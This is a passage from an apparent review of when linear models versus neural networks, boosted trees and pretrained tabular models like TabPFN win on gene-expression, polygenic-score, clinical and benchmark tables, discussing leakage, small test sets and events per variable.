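The mixture of samples may have helped the network at the other end of the curve. A network trained only on cell lines was 99.4% accurate on other cell lines but 66.3% accurate on patients, so the signs of cancer differ between cell lines and patients. A rule that recognises the type of sample and then applies the appropriate test is nonlinear. For individual cancers, with 500 to 1,000 training samples, no method was significantly better than the others. On a second collection, which contained only patients, all the methods scored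 between 97.7% and 99.1% at detecting cancer, which left little room for any method to outperform the rest.

### Nonlinear signal that adds nothing

A tie between a linear classifier and a network could mean that the data contain no nonlinear signal. Heil, Crawford and Greene (2023) tested this possibility in *The effect of non-linear signal in classification problems using gene expression*. They trained ridge logistic regression and networks with three and five layers on two public collections, keeping the 5,000 most variable genes and tuning all models the same way. The ratio n/d ranged from about 0.1 to 4. Logistic regression was slightly better than both networks at predicting a sample's tissue, with 31 tissues in one collection and 21 in the other. The networks were slightly better at predicting the donor's sex.

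Heil and colleagues then removed the linear signal by adjusting each gene to have the same average in every class. The linear classifiers fell to chance, but the networks still did better. The data therefore contained nonlinear signal, but the networks had gained little or nothing from it while the linear signal was present.

A simulation in the same study shows how this can happen. Half of the 5,000 simulated genes averaged 0 in one class and 6 in the other, with a standard deviation of 1. The remaining genes averaged 0 in one class, and in the other they were centred on either 6 or −6 with equal probability. A cut-off at 3 on a single gene from the first, linear group is wrong only 0.13% of the time, so the 2,500 genes in that group leave no errors for the rest to correct. Real tissues are probably similar. Liver and lung differ in the average activity of so many genes that subtler differences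 rarely change the answer.

Many samples in these collections also come from the same donors, so the effective number of examples is smaller than n, just as the effective dimension is smaller than d.

### Polygenic scores

A polygenic score multiplies each of a person's variants by a weight and adds up the results, so applying a threshold to the score gives a linear classifier. Deep networks could in principle improve on it by using interactions, where one variant matters only in the presence of another.

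Kelemen, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of deep-learning-based approaches to improve polygenic scores*, tested networks on 28 traits, 21 of them cancers, using 75,000 training participants from UK Biobank and 1,188,672 variants (n/d = 0.06). To measure the value of nonlinearity, they also trained each network without its activation functions, which makes it a linear model with the same number of weights. The r² of the nonlinear versions was typically 7% higher in relative terms, but still only about 93% of the r² of published polygenic scores.

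Other research groups had built those published scores from at least 50,000 people outside UK Biobank. The networks also benefited from that data, because Kelemen and colleagues multiplied each variant by its published weight before giving it to the network. A network that added up its inputs would therefore have reproduced the score. The networks probably did worse because they had to learn how to combine more than a million inputs from 75,000 people.

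Their simulations show that a network's lead is hard to interpret. When a simulated trait depended only on separate effects of individual variants, nonlinear networks still beat linear ones by 3.7%. Correlations between neighbouring variants can explain this. Suppose variant C raises disease risk but is not measured, and people usually have C only if they carry both A and B. The risk then seems to depend on an interaction between A and B. A network can exploit this pattern, but so can a linear method with a better model of the correlations.

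Even when genetic variants interact, nonlinear networks gain less over linear ones than one might expect. When a simulated trait came entirely from four-way interactions, the nonlinear networks did only about 10% better. This is because a linear function can capture much of an interaction. Suppose that half of a population carries variant A, half independently carries variant B, and a disease affects everyone with both variants and nobody else. A linear function of the two variants explains two-thirds of the variation in who has the disease, and with a suitable threshold it classifies everybody correctly.

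Networks have won on some diseases, however. Zhu, Ghose and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal deep learning enhances genomic risk prediction for cardiometabolic diseases*, describe DeepGP, which processes variants in their order along each chromosome. They tested it on eight diseases in UK Biobank, after reducing 13 million variants to about 100,000 per disease. They used equal numbers of patients and healthy people, which implies roughly 15,000 training participants for stroke and 55,000 for coronary artery disease.

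| Disease | AUC, DeepGP | AUC, boosted trees | AUC, polygenic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myocardial infarction | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| Coronary artery disease | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Stroke | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| Type 2 diabetes | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.60 |

All three methods also used age, sex and measures of ancestry. Part of DeepGP's lead may come from handling age more flexibly, since the polygenic score was combined with these variables in a logistic regression. Zhu and colleagues built the score in the table from their own balanced training sets, which leave out most of the healthy participants. They partly addressed this weakness with a second test, in which DeepGP also beat a more advanced polygenic method trained on a much larger sample with the natural share of patients. In their early experiments, ordinary fully connected and convolutional networks were not meaningfully better than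 boosted trees, so DeepGP's architecture seems to have mattered.

In *CuGen*, a lasso trained on UK Biobank had an AUC of 0.76 for coronary heart disease on 67,299 held-out people, about the same as DeepGP's 0.74 for coronary artery disease. This shows how strong a linear baseline can be, but it doesn't rank the two methods because the disease definitions and test groups differ.

Type 1 diabetes is another plausible case for a nonlinear model, because a small group of immune genes accounts for much of the inherited risk. Sigurdsson and colleagues (2023), in *Deep integrative models for large-scale human genomics*, trained models on eight traits in 413,736 people, and their network's AUC for type 1 diabetes was 0.04 higher than the lasso's. The evidence for Alzheimer's disease is weaker. Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Deep learning-based polygenic risk analysis for Alzheimer's disease prediction*,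 report that a network did better than the lasso, but they compared its best AUC, 0.84, with an AUC of 0.74 from a different publication. In plants, *A comparison of classical and machine learning-based phenotype prediction methods* reports that no neural network was the best of the 12 methods on any real trait, while the elastic net was best on three.

### How leaks inflate accuracy

Analysts who choose genes before splitting the data, instead of within each training fold, can greatly overestimate accuracy. Suppose the hospital's 100 diagnoses were coin flips, unrelated to any of the 10,000 genes. An analyst picks the 50 genes that correlate best with the diagnosis across all 100 patients, then runs tenfold cross-validation on those genes. By chance, each chosen gene appears to differ between the classes by about 0.6 standard deviations. The withheld patients helped determine which genes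 were chosen, so the pattern appears in them too. An averaging classifier would score about 98% in this cross-validation but 50% on new patients. Choosing the genes again within each training fold brings the estimate back to about 50%.

Zhu and colleagues made a mild version of this mistake. They selected variants before creating the cross-validation folds, which may have inflated the scores they used for tuning. They had already set aside the final test group, so the results in the table do not have this problem.

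Batch effects cause a similar leak even without any selection. Samples processed together in one laboratory share technical differences that come from, for example, the chemicals used or the age of the machine. If one laboratory supplied mostly tumours and another mostly healthy tissue, a classifier can learn to recognise the laboratory. A random split puts samples from each laboratory in both the training and test sets, so the classifier can score well on the test set and still fail at a new hospital. Genotype data have the same problem when ancestry or testing kits differ between the classes.

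To prevent leakage between folds, Heil and colleagues kept all samples from a study in the same fold, or all samples from a donor when the data came from a single project. When they split one collection by sample instead, the scores rose substantially, but the linear models and networks kept the same ranking. A leak can therefore exaggerate every model's performance without favouring the complex model. It distorts the comparison if it affects only one method's preparation, or if a paper compares its new network's leaky score with a clean score published elsewhere. A flexible model may also be better at memorising which laboratory goes with which label, but Heil and colleagues saw no sign of that.

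### Test sets of a few dozen people

Suppose that a classifier is right about 36 of 40 test patients, or 90%. A true accuracy p is compatible with this result if 90% lies within about two standard deviations of it, which means

|0.9 − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/40).

Solving for p gives a 95% Wilson interval from 77% to 96%. A second classifier that got 33 patients right would have an interval from 68% to 91%, which overlaps most of the first.

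Comparing the two classifiers on the same patients is more informative, because the result then depends only on the patients for whom exactly one classifier is right. When the first alone is right about four patients and the second alone about one, the difference could easily be chance, since two equally good classifiers would produce a split at least that uneven 38% of the time.

Choosing the best of many settings on the same test data biases the results. In *Benchmarking end-to-end genotype-to-phenotype prediction workflows across 80 openSNP phenotypes*, Muneeb, Ascher and colleagues (2026) used genotypes that volunteers had posted online to predict 80 yes-or-no traits. The median candidate trait had 55 people, so its test set had about 14. For each method, they reported the settings with the highest average test AUC over five splits. Polygenic scores came first on 53 traits and networks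 or other machine-learning methods on 27, but the best methods of the two kinds scored within five points of each other on 41% of the traits.

A score with no predictive value, tested on 55 people with half in each class, has an AUC that varies around 50% with a standard deviation of about 8 points. The best of 50 unrelated scores of this kind would average about 68%. In the benchmark, the strongest polygenic tool averaged 68.2% when the best of 675 settings was chosen for each trait, and the networks averaged 65.3% with the best of 560. Many of those settings give similar predictions, so the bias is smaller than it would be for unrelated scores, but nobody can tell how much of either figure is due to chance. The highest scores also came from the smallest groups, as expected if chance played a large part. Muneeb and colleagues warn against reading such scores as evidence that a method is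 ready for use.

### Networks that barely got a test

Some researchers now take for granted the common belief that deep networks fail on small biological datasets. In *Benchmarking Machine Learning Models for Multi-Omics-Based Breast Cancer Prediction*, Paudel and Baduwal (2026) argue that networks need far more than their 549 patients, and they leave deep learning mainly to future work. They trained one small network, however, on their 1,687 molecular measurements to predict whether a breast tumour responds to oestrogen. It classified 99 of 110 test patients correctly, compared with 98 for logistic regression and 103 for a random forest.

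A one-patient gap is too small to show whether networks or linear models are better here. Even the forest's five-patient lead over logistic regression is weak evidence. In the most favourable case, the forest corrected five of the linear model's mistakes and made no new ones. If two methods were equally good, five such disagreements would all favour the same method one time in 16. The cross-validation accuracies for all six classical methods equal their test accuracies to two decimal places, so they are probably not separate measurements.

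Ebiele, Bendechache and Brennan (2026), in *KGroups*, compare ways of choosing genes on 14 biological data sets with 50 to 203 samples and 325 to 22,283 inputs. They call data of this size "not eligible" for deep networks but include a simple network with default settings among their six classifiers. For their main results, they report the highest cross-validation accuracy among 594 combinations of classifier and number of genes. With 60 patients and a true accuracy of 80%, the best of just ten equally good, unrelated combinations would score about 88% on average.

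Other comparisons are biased in favour of the network. *A Neural Network Framework for Predicting the Tissue-of-Origin* compares a network with logistic regression whose parameter C is 10,000. In the software it used, C is the inverse of the penalty strength and defaults to 1, so the linear baseline had almost no regularisation.

### Predicting what happens when a gene is switched on

Biologists can switch a gene on or off in a dish of cells and record how thousands of other genes respond. Models then try to predict the response to genes, or pairs of genes, that nobody has tested. This is regression, and the relevant n is the number of tested genes and pairs, however many cells the experiment contains. In 2025 Constantin Ahlmann-Eltze, Wolfgang Huber and Simon Anders reported that several deep models, most of them pretrained on large collections of cells, did not beat simple baselines. In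 one test the models learned from 100 single genes and 62 pairs. None predicted the responses to the remaining pairs as well as the sum of the two single-gene responses did. Other researchers replied that the usual error measures reward predictions close to the average response, since most genes barely react, and that deep models do beat that average when the measure gives more weight to the genes that react. Beating the average does not settle the comparison with the sum, which is different for every pair.

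### Why these results are hard to compare with images

A collection of 500 tumours has a lower n/d than a collection of 500 digits, but it also has about 75 times as many inputs, columns with no useful order, and noisier measurements and labels. The noise alone can make a linear classifier and a network perform equally well. If ridge wins on the tumours and a convolutional network wins on the digits, we can't tell from those results which difference was responsible.

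Experiments that change only the number of genes or only the number of samples are more informative, but their results can still disagree. Hanczar and colleagues' network moved ahead at about 3,000 samples. Heil and colleagues also varied the training set size, but their networks had not overtaken logistic regression at predicting tissue type even with well over 10,000 samples. The two studies used different labels and selected genes differently, so a crossover found in one expression task can't be assumed to hold in another.

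## Surveys of tables with few columns

Most tables in medicine, banking and public administration have perhaps 5 to 500 columns and between a few hundred and a few million rows, so n/d runs from about ten into the thousands. At the upper end of that range, a linear classifier has almost no variance, and a more flexible model could do better by having less bias. Systematic reviews and large benchmarks show how often it does, and by how much.

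### Clinical prediction

Christodoulou, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *A systematic review shows no performance benefit of machine learning*, collected studies that used both logistic regression and a machine-learning method to predict a yes-or-no outcome, such as death or readmission to hospital. They screened 927 articles published between January 2016 and August 2017. They excluded studies of images, signals and other high-dimensional data. They also excluded articles that introduced a new method, whose comparisons are the most likely to favour that method.

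The 71 studies that remained had a median sample size of 1,250 patients and a median of 19 candidate predictors, which gives an n/d of about 66. The most common machine-learning methods were single decision trees, random forests, neural networks and support vector machines. Only three of the 26 studies with neural networks used more than one hidden layer, so the review provides little evidence about deep models. It counts ridge and lasso as logistic regression.

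The studies reported AUCs for 282 comparisons. Christodoulou and colleagues rated a comparison as at high risk of bias if they found, or could not rule out, any of five problems, such as faulty validation or different predictors for the two methods. They measured the difference between the two methods in logit(AUC), which is ln(AUC / (1 − AUC)). The last column converts their average differences to AUC, assuming logistic regression has an AUC of 0.75.

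| Comparisons | Number | Average lead of machine learning, logit(AUC) | Machine-learning AUC if logistic regression has 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk of bias | 145 | 0.00 (−0.18 to 0.18) | 0.75 (0.71 to 0.78) |
| High risk of bias | 137 | 0.34 (0.20 to 0.47) | 0.81 (0.79 to 0.83) |

In the sounder comparisons, machine learning had no advantage on average, although the interval allows a gap of three or four points either way. Single decision trees did worse than the other machine-learning methods, so forests and networks probably did slightly better than the average. Bias may not fully explain machine learning's lead in the high-risk group, because those studies could differ in other ways too.

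Seven studies had more than 100 predictors. The median difference in AUC across their 23 comparisons was −0.005, slightly in favour of logistic regression, though all 23 were at high risk of bias. These comparisons therefore did not show the advantage that advocates of machine learning often claim for it when there are many predictors.

Results are similar in reviews of single diseases. *Systematic evaluation of predictive models for futile recanalization before thrombectomy* covers models that predict which stroke patients will do badly even after doctors reopen the blocked artery. Regression models had a mean AUC of 0.83 (range 0.78 to 0.87), and machine-learning models had a mean of 0.81 (range 0.65 to 0.98). One would expect this wider spread from flexible models trained on small samples. *Methodological conduct of prognostic prediction models developed using machine learning in oncology*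 cites a review of breast cancer survival models in which machine learning brought a negligible improvement.

### Events per variable

Instead of n/d, medical statisticians often use events per variable, which is the number of patients in the rarer outcome class divided by the number of candidate predictors. With 1,000 patients, 100 deaths and 20 predictors, n/d is 50 but there are only five events per variable. The small number of deaths limits how precisely one can estimate the difference between the classes, so these 1,000 patients give about the same precision as 360 patients would if half had died.

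A common rule for logistic regression is to have at least ten events per variable. The median in the studies that Christodoulou and colleagues reviewed was eight.

In *Modern modelling techniques are data hungry*, van der Ploeg, Austin and Steyerberg (2014) studied how many events flexible methods need. They started with 1,282 patients with head and neck cancer, 1,731 with traumatic brain injury and 3,181 with minor head injury. Each group had 7 to 12 predictors. They copied each patient 6 to 20 times to create large artificial populations. They then fitted a reference model, drew new outcomes at random from its predicted risks, and trained five methods on samples of increasing size.

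A method has an advantage on outcomes that it generated itself, so each of the five methods generated the outcomes in turn, as the reference. The table shows the AUCs for new brain injury patients after training on 8,655 patients, with about 190 events per variable.

| Trained method | Outcomes from logistic regression | Outcomes from a neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.806 | 0.762 |
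| Neural network | 0.800 | 0.802 |
| Random forest | 0.744 | 0.776 |

With this many events, the network lost almost nothing when the true rule was linear and gained four points when it was not.

The researchers called a method stable once its AUC on the training patients exceeded its AUC on new patients by less than 0.01. Logistic regression typically reached this point at 20 to 50 events per variable. Support vector machines, neural networks and random forests often had not reached it even with more than 200 events per variable. The researchers concluded that these flexible methods may need over ten times as many events as logistic regression.

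That figure is not a crossover point. A random forest fits its training patients almost perfectly at any sample size, so the gap between its training and test AUCs stays large even when it predicts well. In this study, forests did about as well as logistic regression on new patients. The methods ran mostly on default settings, and better tuning could have reduced the number of events they needed. The copying instead favoured methods that can memorise individuals, because copies of one patient appeared in both the training and test halves. When a forest generated the outcomes for brain injury, the trained forest had an AUC of 0.988 and no other method exceeded 0.84.

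No single number of events per variable works for every problem. *Adequate sample size for developing prediction models* tested 2 to 50 events per variable in models with 3 to 12 predictors, and concluded that the sample size needed is not simply related to this ratio. With one predictor and an outcome that affects half of all patients, a rule of ten events per variable requires only 20 patients. But a sample that small gives an estimate of even the overall risk that is accurate only to within about 22 percentage points.

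Researchers can also make the ratio look better by counting only the variables in the final model. *Traditional statistics and artificial intelligence-based prognostic models for predicting type 2 diabetes* lists a study of 148 women, 21 of whom developed diabetes, as having three events per predictor, which is 21 divided by the seven predictors in that model. The study had chosen those seven from more than 300 candidates, so it had about 0.07 events per candidate.

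### Additive models against networks

A generalised additive model replaces each weight in a linear model with a curve:

score = g₁(x₁) + g₂(x₂) + … + g_d(x_d).

Each g is a smooth function fitted to the data, with a penalty on roughness. The model can represent a U-shaped effect or a gradual threshold in any input, but this basic form has no interactions between inputs. Comparing it with a network therefore mainly tests whether learning interactions helps.

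Doohan, Kook and Burke (2026), in *Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications*, found 143 peer-reviewed articles that had applied both kinds of model to real tabular data. The articles covered 430 data sets, 68% of them for regression, with a median of 1,400 rows and seven predictors. The networks were mostly small. Among the data sets for which the articles gave the number of hidden layers, networks with one hidden layer were used on 70%.

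According to the articles themselves, the network was better on 27% of data sets, the additive model was better on 19%, and the two tied on 9%. The articles gave no clear verdict on the remaining 46%, often because they were about some third model. Counting verdicts also ignores the size of each lead.

Doohan and colleagues reanalysed the reported errors. For each data set, they took the logarithm of the additive model's error divided by the network's, and related it to the year, the field, the number of rows, the number of predictors and the size of the network. They also let the average log ratio differ between articles, because results from the same research team tend to be similar. On three common measures of error, they found no overall difference between additive models and networks.

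The numbers of rows and predictors had clear effects only in the AUC analysis, which covered 111 data sets from 37 articles. With 350 rows or fewer, additive models did better in studies published before 2017. With 2,800 rows or more, networks were slightly ahead until about 2015. In later studies neither difference was significant. The effect of the number of predictors was small and disappeared without the data sets that had missing information. In the larger analysis of regression errors, the only significant effect of sample size was for data sets whose size the articles had not reported.

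The evidence for these trends is weak. In the AUC analysis, 97% of the variation that the recorded characteristics could not explain was between articles, so the 111 data sets carry little more information than 37 independent results would. The analysis estimated 22 coefficients, so it had fewer than two articles for each. By the standards of events per variable, that is too few to trust a pattern that appears and then fades over the years. The variation between articles suggests that who runs a comparison, and how, matters more than the shape of the table.

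### Boosted trees against networks

Boosted trees add up the predictions of many small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of the trees before it. Every split compares one column with a cut-off, so a tree can represent a sharp threshold with a single split and can leave out irrelevant columns. Like the lasso, boosted trees depend on the original columns and would lose this advantage if the data were rotated.

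Léo Grinsztajn, Edouard Oyallon and Gaël Varoquaux (2022) found that tree-based models still outperformed deep learning on typical tables, and asked why. For *TabArena*, Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) checked the 47 data sets behind that finding, along with those of 12 other benchmarks. Only 12 of the 47 met their criteria. The 2022 comparison also used a single validation split for tuning and did not average models with different settings.

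The TabArena team examined 1,053 data sets and kept 51. They rejected duplicates, tables derived from images, data generated by a formula, and tasks that did not come from a real prediction problem. They also required 500 to 250,000 training rows and a task for which a random split into training and test rows makes sense.

They then tested 16 methods, most of them with up to 200 random settings and eightfold cross-validation. They ranked the methods by Elo rating, a system from chess that turns wins and losses into points. A method with a 400-point lead over another should beat it on about 91% of data sets.

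CatBoost, a boosted-tree program, came first when each method used only its best single setting, in line with the 2022 finding. When the team averaged the predictions of several settings of the same method, the top three were TabM (a network), LightGBM (boosted trees) and RealMLP (another network), and CatBoost fell to fourth. A combination of all the methods beat every individual one, and the team calls the contest between trees and networks a false dichotomy.

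*Seldon TFM family* (2026) describes the TabArena leaderboard of November 2026, which had 109 entries, with models pretrained on other tables in the top places. Among methods trained only on the table at hand, networks and boosted trees perform similarly. *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026), published at the end of October, gives ratings of 1,476 for RealMLP, 1,422 for TabM, 1,411 for LightGBM and 1,400 for CatBoost, all with tuning and averaging. RealMLP's 65-point lead over LightGBM implies that it wins on about 59% of data sets, and their confidence intervals just overlap.

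### How much a linear classifier loses

*Beyond IID* (2026) introduced BeyondArena, a larger benchmark of 142 data sets chosen from 1,128, with between 100 and a million training rows each. Some tasks test a model on later dates, or on hospitals or countries absent from the training data. Cheng and colleagues rate 41 entries on this benchmark, including linear models. The table shows methods with tuning and averaging. Ratings are comparable only within a column.

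| Method | 98 classification data sets | 44 regression data sets |
|---|---|---|
| RealMLP (network) | 1,206 | 1,274 |
| TabM (network) | 1,171 | 1,178 |
| CatBoost (boosted trees) | 1,169 | 1,182 |
| LightGBM (boosted trees) | 1,143 | 1,170 |
| Random forest | 962 | 924 |
| Linear model | 949 | 793 |

On the classification tasks, these ratings imply that CatBoost beats the linear classifier on about 78% of data sets and RealMLP beats it on about 82%. The linear classifier's average rank was almost the same as the random forest's, but its ranks varied more. Its harmonic mean rank, which gives extra weight to good ranks, was 16.6, compared with 22.0 for the forest. The linear classifier is evidently among the better methods on some tables and among the worst on others.

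The typical margin is small. In the benchmark, the best method on each data set would cut the linear classifier's error by 31% on average and CatBoost's by 21%. If the best method had an AUC of 0.90, CatBoost's would be about 0.87 and the linear classifier's about 0.86. That difference may be worth a lot of money to a bank with 100,000 loans, but a hospital with 1,000 patients would have trouble detecting it.

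The linear model does much worse in regression, where RealMLP should beat it on about 94% of data sets. A probable reason is that regression penalises every departure from the true curve, while the AUC depends only on how a model ranks the rows.

Networks also need more tuning than boosted trees. With default settings, RealMLP's classification rating was 1,026 and CatBoost's was 1,119. Without tuning, trees are therefore likely to beat networks, whichever model ranks first on the leaderboard.

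### Thresholds, interactions and weak signals

Linear classifiers do worse when risk does not rise or fall steadily with an input, as with the hormone whose low and high levels both signalled disease. Trees, networks and additive models can learn both cut-offs. A linear classifier can too if the analyst adds a column for the distance from the normal level. Few analysts try this, and only seven of the 71 clinical studies checked for nonlinear effects in their logistic regressions.

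An interaction may reduce a linear classifier's performance only slightly, as with the two genetic variants that together cause a disease, and can even leave the AUC unchanged. Suppose that a quarter of patients have neither of two risk factors and a 10% risk, half have exactly one and a 20% risk, and a quarter have both and a 60% risk. This is a strong interaction, since two factors acting separately on the odds would give patients with both a 36% risk. Logistic regression without an interaction term estimates the three risks at about 7%, 23% and 57%. These estimates are slightly wrong but rank the patients correctly, so the AUC is the same as for a model that uses the true risks. The errors would show up only in a check of calibration, which compares predicted risks with observed ones. Fifty-six of the 71 clinical studies did not discuss calibration.

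An interaction lowers a linear model's AUC only if it reverses the order of some patients, as in an XOR pattern. Researchers may remove the predictors involved in such interactions before they train any model. In 41 of the 71 studies, they used the data to select variables beforehand, and a selection that tests predictors one at a time discards any that matter only in combination.

Expert knowledge has a similar effect. Doctors record blood pressure and tumour stage because higher values usually mean higher risk. Tumour stage combines the size and spread of a cancer into one scale, which leaves the classifier less nonlinear structure to learn.

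Weak signals also favour linear rules, because noise makes the boundary between classes more linear. This happened when Schulz and colleagues added noise to the digits. Christodoulou and colleagues suggest that machine learning works best where the signal is strong, as in handwriting recognition, and note that the signal in clinical prediction is often weak.

A small sample adds to the problem. With 19 predictors there are 190 squares and pairwise products. A study with 1,250 patients, 18% of whom have the outcome, has about 1.2 events for each product, too few to learn many interactions reliably. The bank has 20 facts about each borrower, which give 210 such products, and about 476 loans for each. Boosted trees and networks have a much better chance of outperforming linear classifiers there.

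### Surveys that mix n, d and everything else

Few surveys can separate the effect of n from that of d. Christodoulou and colleagues did not try, and recommend comparing different scenarios on the same data sets. Doohan and colleagues sorted tables into bands by number of rows and by number of predictors, but not by the ratio of the two. BeyondArena reports results separately for tables with up to 100 columns and for wider ones, and for four ranges of row counts. But each group contains different data sets, so differences in subject matter could explain a change in ranking between groups. A cleaner test is to draw smaller samples from each table, as the 2003 comparison of trees with logistic regression did, and to remove columns while keeping the rows fixed.

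Published comparisons also tend to favour the new method. Doohan and colleagues recount the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin's argument that publication bias often exaggerates gaps between models that perform almost equally well. Shared benchmarks reduce this problem by running every method under the same rules, but they do not remove it. Some of the TabArena team helped develop methods that they ranked, which they disclose. The developers of TabM and RealMLP supplied the ranges of settings for their own networks, while the ranges for the linear model came from an earlier benchmark. A linear model has few settings to tune, so this probably did it little harm. It was hurt more by receiving the columns largely unchanged, without the extra terms that a statistician would normally try.

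## Models pretrained on other tables

Ridge and the lasso each make a simple assumption about the weights, and with 100 patients and 10,000 genes that assumption determines many of the diagnoses. Since 2021, researchers have built networks that learn their assumptions from millions of artificial tables before they are given any real data. These networks now lead the benchmarks on tables with few columns. On wide tables, they are the most direct challenge to the rule that linear models do better when there are few examples and many inputs.

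### How a prior-fitted network works

Müller, Hollmann and colleagues (2021), in *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference*, introduced the method. They start with a program, called the prior, that generates artificial prediction problems at random. Training repeats three steps:

1. The program picks a rule that links inputs to labels, generates a table that follows it, and hides the labels of some rows.
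2. The network takes in the whole table and outputs probabilities for the hidden labels.
3. The training procedure adjusts the network's weights to make the true hidden labels more probable.

After the network is trained on millions of tables, its weights stay fixed. An analyst gives it the labelled and new rows of a real table together, and it predicts labels for the new rows in a single pass. This is called in-context learning because the labelled examples are part of the input.

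The network is a transformer, the design behind language models. It represents each row, or in later versions each cell, as a list of numbers, and repeatedly updates each list with a weighted average of the others. It calculates the weights from the data, so it can give some patients or genes more weight than others.

### An average over rules

Suppose the program uses only two rules, equally often. Under rule A, a patient's diagnosis matches the sign of gene A 90% of the time, and rule B works the same way with gene B. The table has one labelled patient, whose two genes have opposite signs and whose diagnosis matches the sign of gene A. Rule A produces such a table nine times as often as rule B.

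A new patient is positive for gene A and negative for gene B. Among all the tables that look like this one, the hidden diagnosis is positive in 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of cases. Predicting 82% gives the lowest average loss, so training moves the network towards that prediction. A second labelled patient like the first raises the odds in favour of rule A to 81 to 1 and the best prediction to 89%.

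In general, if D stands for the labelled rows, x for the new row and t for a rule, the best prediction is

p(y | x, D) = Σₜ p(y | x, t) p(t | D),

which averages the predictions of all the rules, each weighted by its plausibility given the labelled rows. Müller and colleagues proved that their training loss is lowest when the network outputs exactly this average. They tested a network on Gaussian processes, a family of models for which the exact average is known, and its predictions were almost indistinguishable from the correct ones.

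An ordinary network with seven million weights has to estimate all of them from the n examples. A prior-fitted network's weights are already set by pretraining, and the n examples only determine which of the program's rules are still plausible. Its variance therefore depends on how much those rules' predictions differ, not on the size of the network. *Uncertainty Quantification and Data Efficiency in AI* describes this as shifting the burden of learning to a single pretraining phase.

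Pretraining does not make up for missing examples, though. If the artificial tables came from the two-cluster model with every direction equally plausible, a perfectly trained network would make the same diagnoses as the plain average of the examples, and at the hospital it would still be wrong 34.7% of the time. A prior-fitted network can beat ridge only if its artificial tables resemble the real one more closely than ridge's assumptions do. The proof's guarantee does not cover a real table unlike any that the program generates.

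### From TabPFN to TabPFN-3.5

TabPFN applied this method to general tables. *TabPFN Unleashed* (2025) explains that the network took in a fixed number of columns, so users padded narrower tables with zeros. They also ran the network several times with the columns in different orders and combined the predictions.

*Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model* (Hollmann, Müller and colleagues, 2025) presents version 2 of TabPFN, for tables of up to 10,000 rows and 500 columns. The team trained the network on about 100 million artificial tables, which took two weeks on eight graphics processors. To make each table, a program draws a random graph whose arrows stand for functions such as small neural networks and decision trees. For each row, it feeds random numbers into the graph's starting points and passes them along the arrows, adding noise on the way. It uses the values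 at some points of the graph as columns and the value at another as the label.

On 29 real classification data sets, TabPFN version 2 with default settings averaged 0.939 and CatBoost, the strongest rival, averaged 0.752, on a scale where the best method on each data set scores 1 and the worst scores 0. These tables had at most 500 columns, so the result is weak evidence of how the model would perform on gene data. A separate statistical study, *TabPFN* (2025), found that the model sometimes beat the lasso even when the lasso's assumptions were correct.

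TabICL, also from 2025, was designed for tables with many rows. It condenses each row into a few lists of numbers and then compares the rows with one another, which takes less computation than comparing every cell.

The company Prior Labs continued the TabPFN line. Its *TabPFN-2.5* (2025) raised the limits to 50,000 rows and 2,000 columns, and its *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) set a record on the TabArena benchmark. The latest version accepts up to 20,000 columns but uses at most 768 of them in each pass.

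### Why wide tables defeated the early versions

Kolberg, Kreuer and colleagues (2025), in *TabPFN-Wide*, tested version 2 and TabICL on predicting cancer subtypes from gene activity. Their table of AUCs includes a random forest for comparison:

| Cancer | Genes | TabPFN version 2 | TabICL | TabPFN-Wide | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast | 18,206 | 0.733 | 0.937 | 0.971 | 0.967 |
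| Colon | 17,261 | 0.710 | 0.828 | 0.954 | 0.911 |
| Glioblastoma | 18,614 | 0.794 | 0.898 | 0.962 | 0.954 |
| Low-grade glioma | 14,260 | 0.973 | 0.973 | 0.988 | 0.986 |
| Ovarian | 14,229 | 0.836 | 0.883 | 0.981 | 0.974 |

Merging similar columns to make the tables narrower improved Version 2's results. Merging cannot add information, so the network must have been using the full tables badly.

Chance correlations are a likely reason. With 100 patients, a gene unrelated to the diagnosis has about a 0.24% chance of correlating with it above 0.3 in absolute value. A table with 500 irrelevant genes would contain about one such gene, while a table with 15,000 would contain about 36. Pretraining on narrow tables does not train a network to discount so many misleading genes.

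Kolberg and colleagues trained version 2 further on wider artificial tables. They started from tables with 50 to 350 columns and added up to thousands more, each a random mixture of a few existing columns plus noise. The added columns imitate the correlated columns of gene data. After 10,000 more training steps, the model, TabPFN-Wide, had much higher AUCs than version 2 on four of the five cancers and did as well on 21 ordinary tables. The maximum width of the training tables (1,500, 5,000 or 8,000 columns) made little difference.

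The same approach did not work for TabICL, and Kolberg and colleagues could not tell whether its architecture or the artificial tables caused the failure. Other researchers reduce the number of inputs instead. *Combining BulkFormer and TabPFN to predict post-transplant function from kidney biopsies* uses a network pretrained on over 500,000 RNA samples to compress data on about 20,000 genes before passing it to TabPFN.

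Kolberg and colleagues compared TabPFN-Wide with random forests, boosted trees and the neural network RealMLP, but not with a linear classifier. Their results therefore cannot show whether TabPFN-Wide beats a tuned ridge or lasso model.

### TabOmics

The TabOmics model (López-García, Bote-Curiel and colleagues, 2026) has 7.3 million weights, about as many as TabPFN version 2 and a thirtieth as many as TabPFN-3.5. It processes all columns together, except those that are constant or empty in the training rows. The team trained it on 2.46 million artificial tables in 2.4 days on one graphics processor. Most of these tables were narrow, but in the last two stages the team added 200 to 3,000 columns to the tables in 30% of the batches.

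They tested it on 46 classification tasks from three collections of wide data. One mixes gene and text data, and the other two, MLOmics and Shamir, contain tumour measurements. The tasks have 62 to 1,993 examples and up to 57,133 columns. The linear baseline is logistic regression with an elastic-net penalty, whose strength was chosen from five values by cross-validation. Each pretrained model averaged eight passes, and TabOmics shuffled the columns and class numbers between passes. The table shows mean AUCs.

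| Method | Mixed (11 tasks) | MLOmics (23) | Shamir (12) | All 46 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabOmics | 0.946 | 0.938 | 0.947 | 0.943 |
| TabPFN-3.5 | 0.948 | 0.938 | 0.945 | 0.942 |
| TabPFN-Wide | 0.942 | 0.930 | 0.943 | 0.936 |
| TabICL, version 2 | 0.912 | 0.922 | 0.935 | 0.923 |
| Boosted trees, untuned | 0.917 | 0.909 | 0.925 | 0.915 |
| Random forest, untuned | 0.927 | 0.905 | 0.920 | 0.914 |
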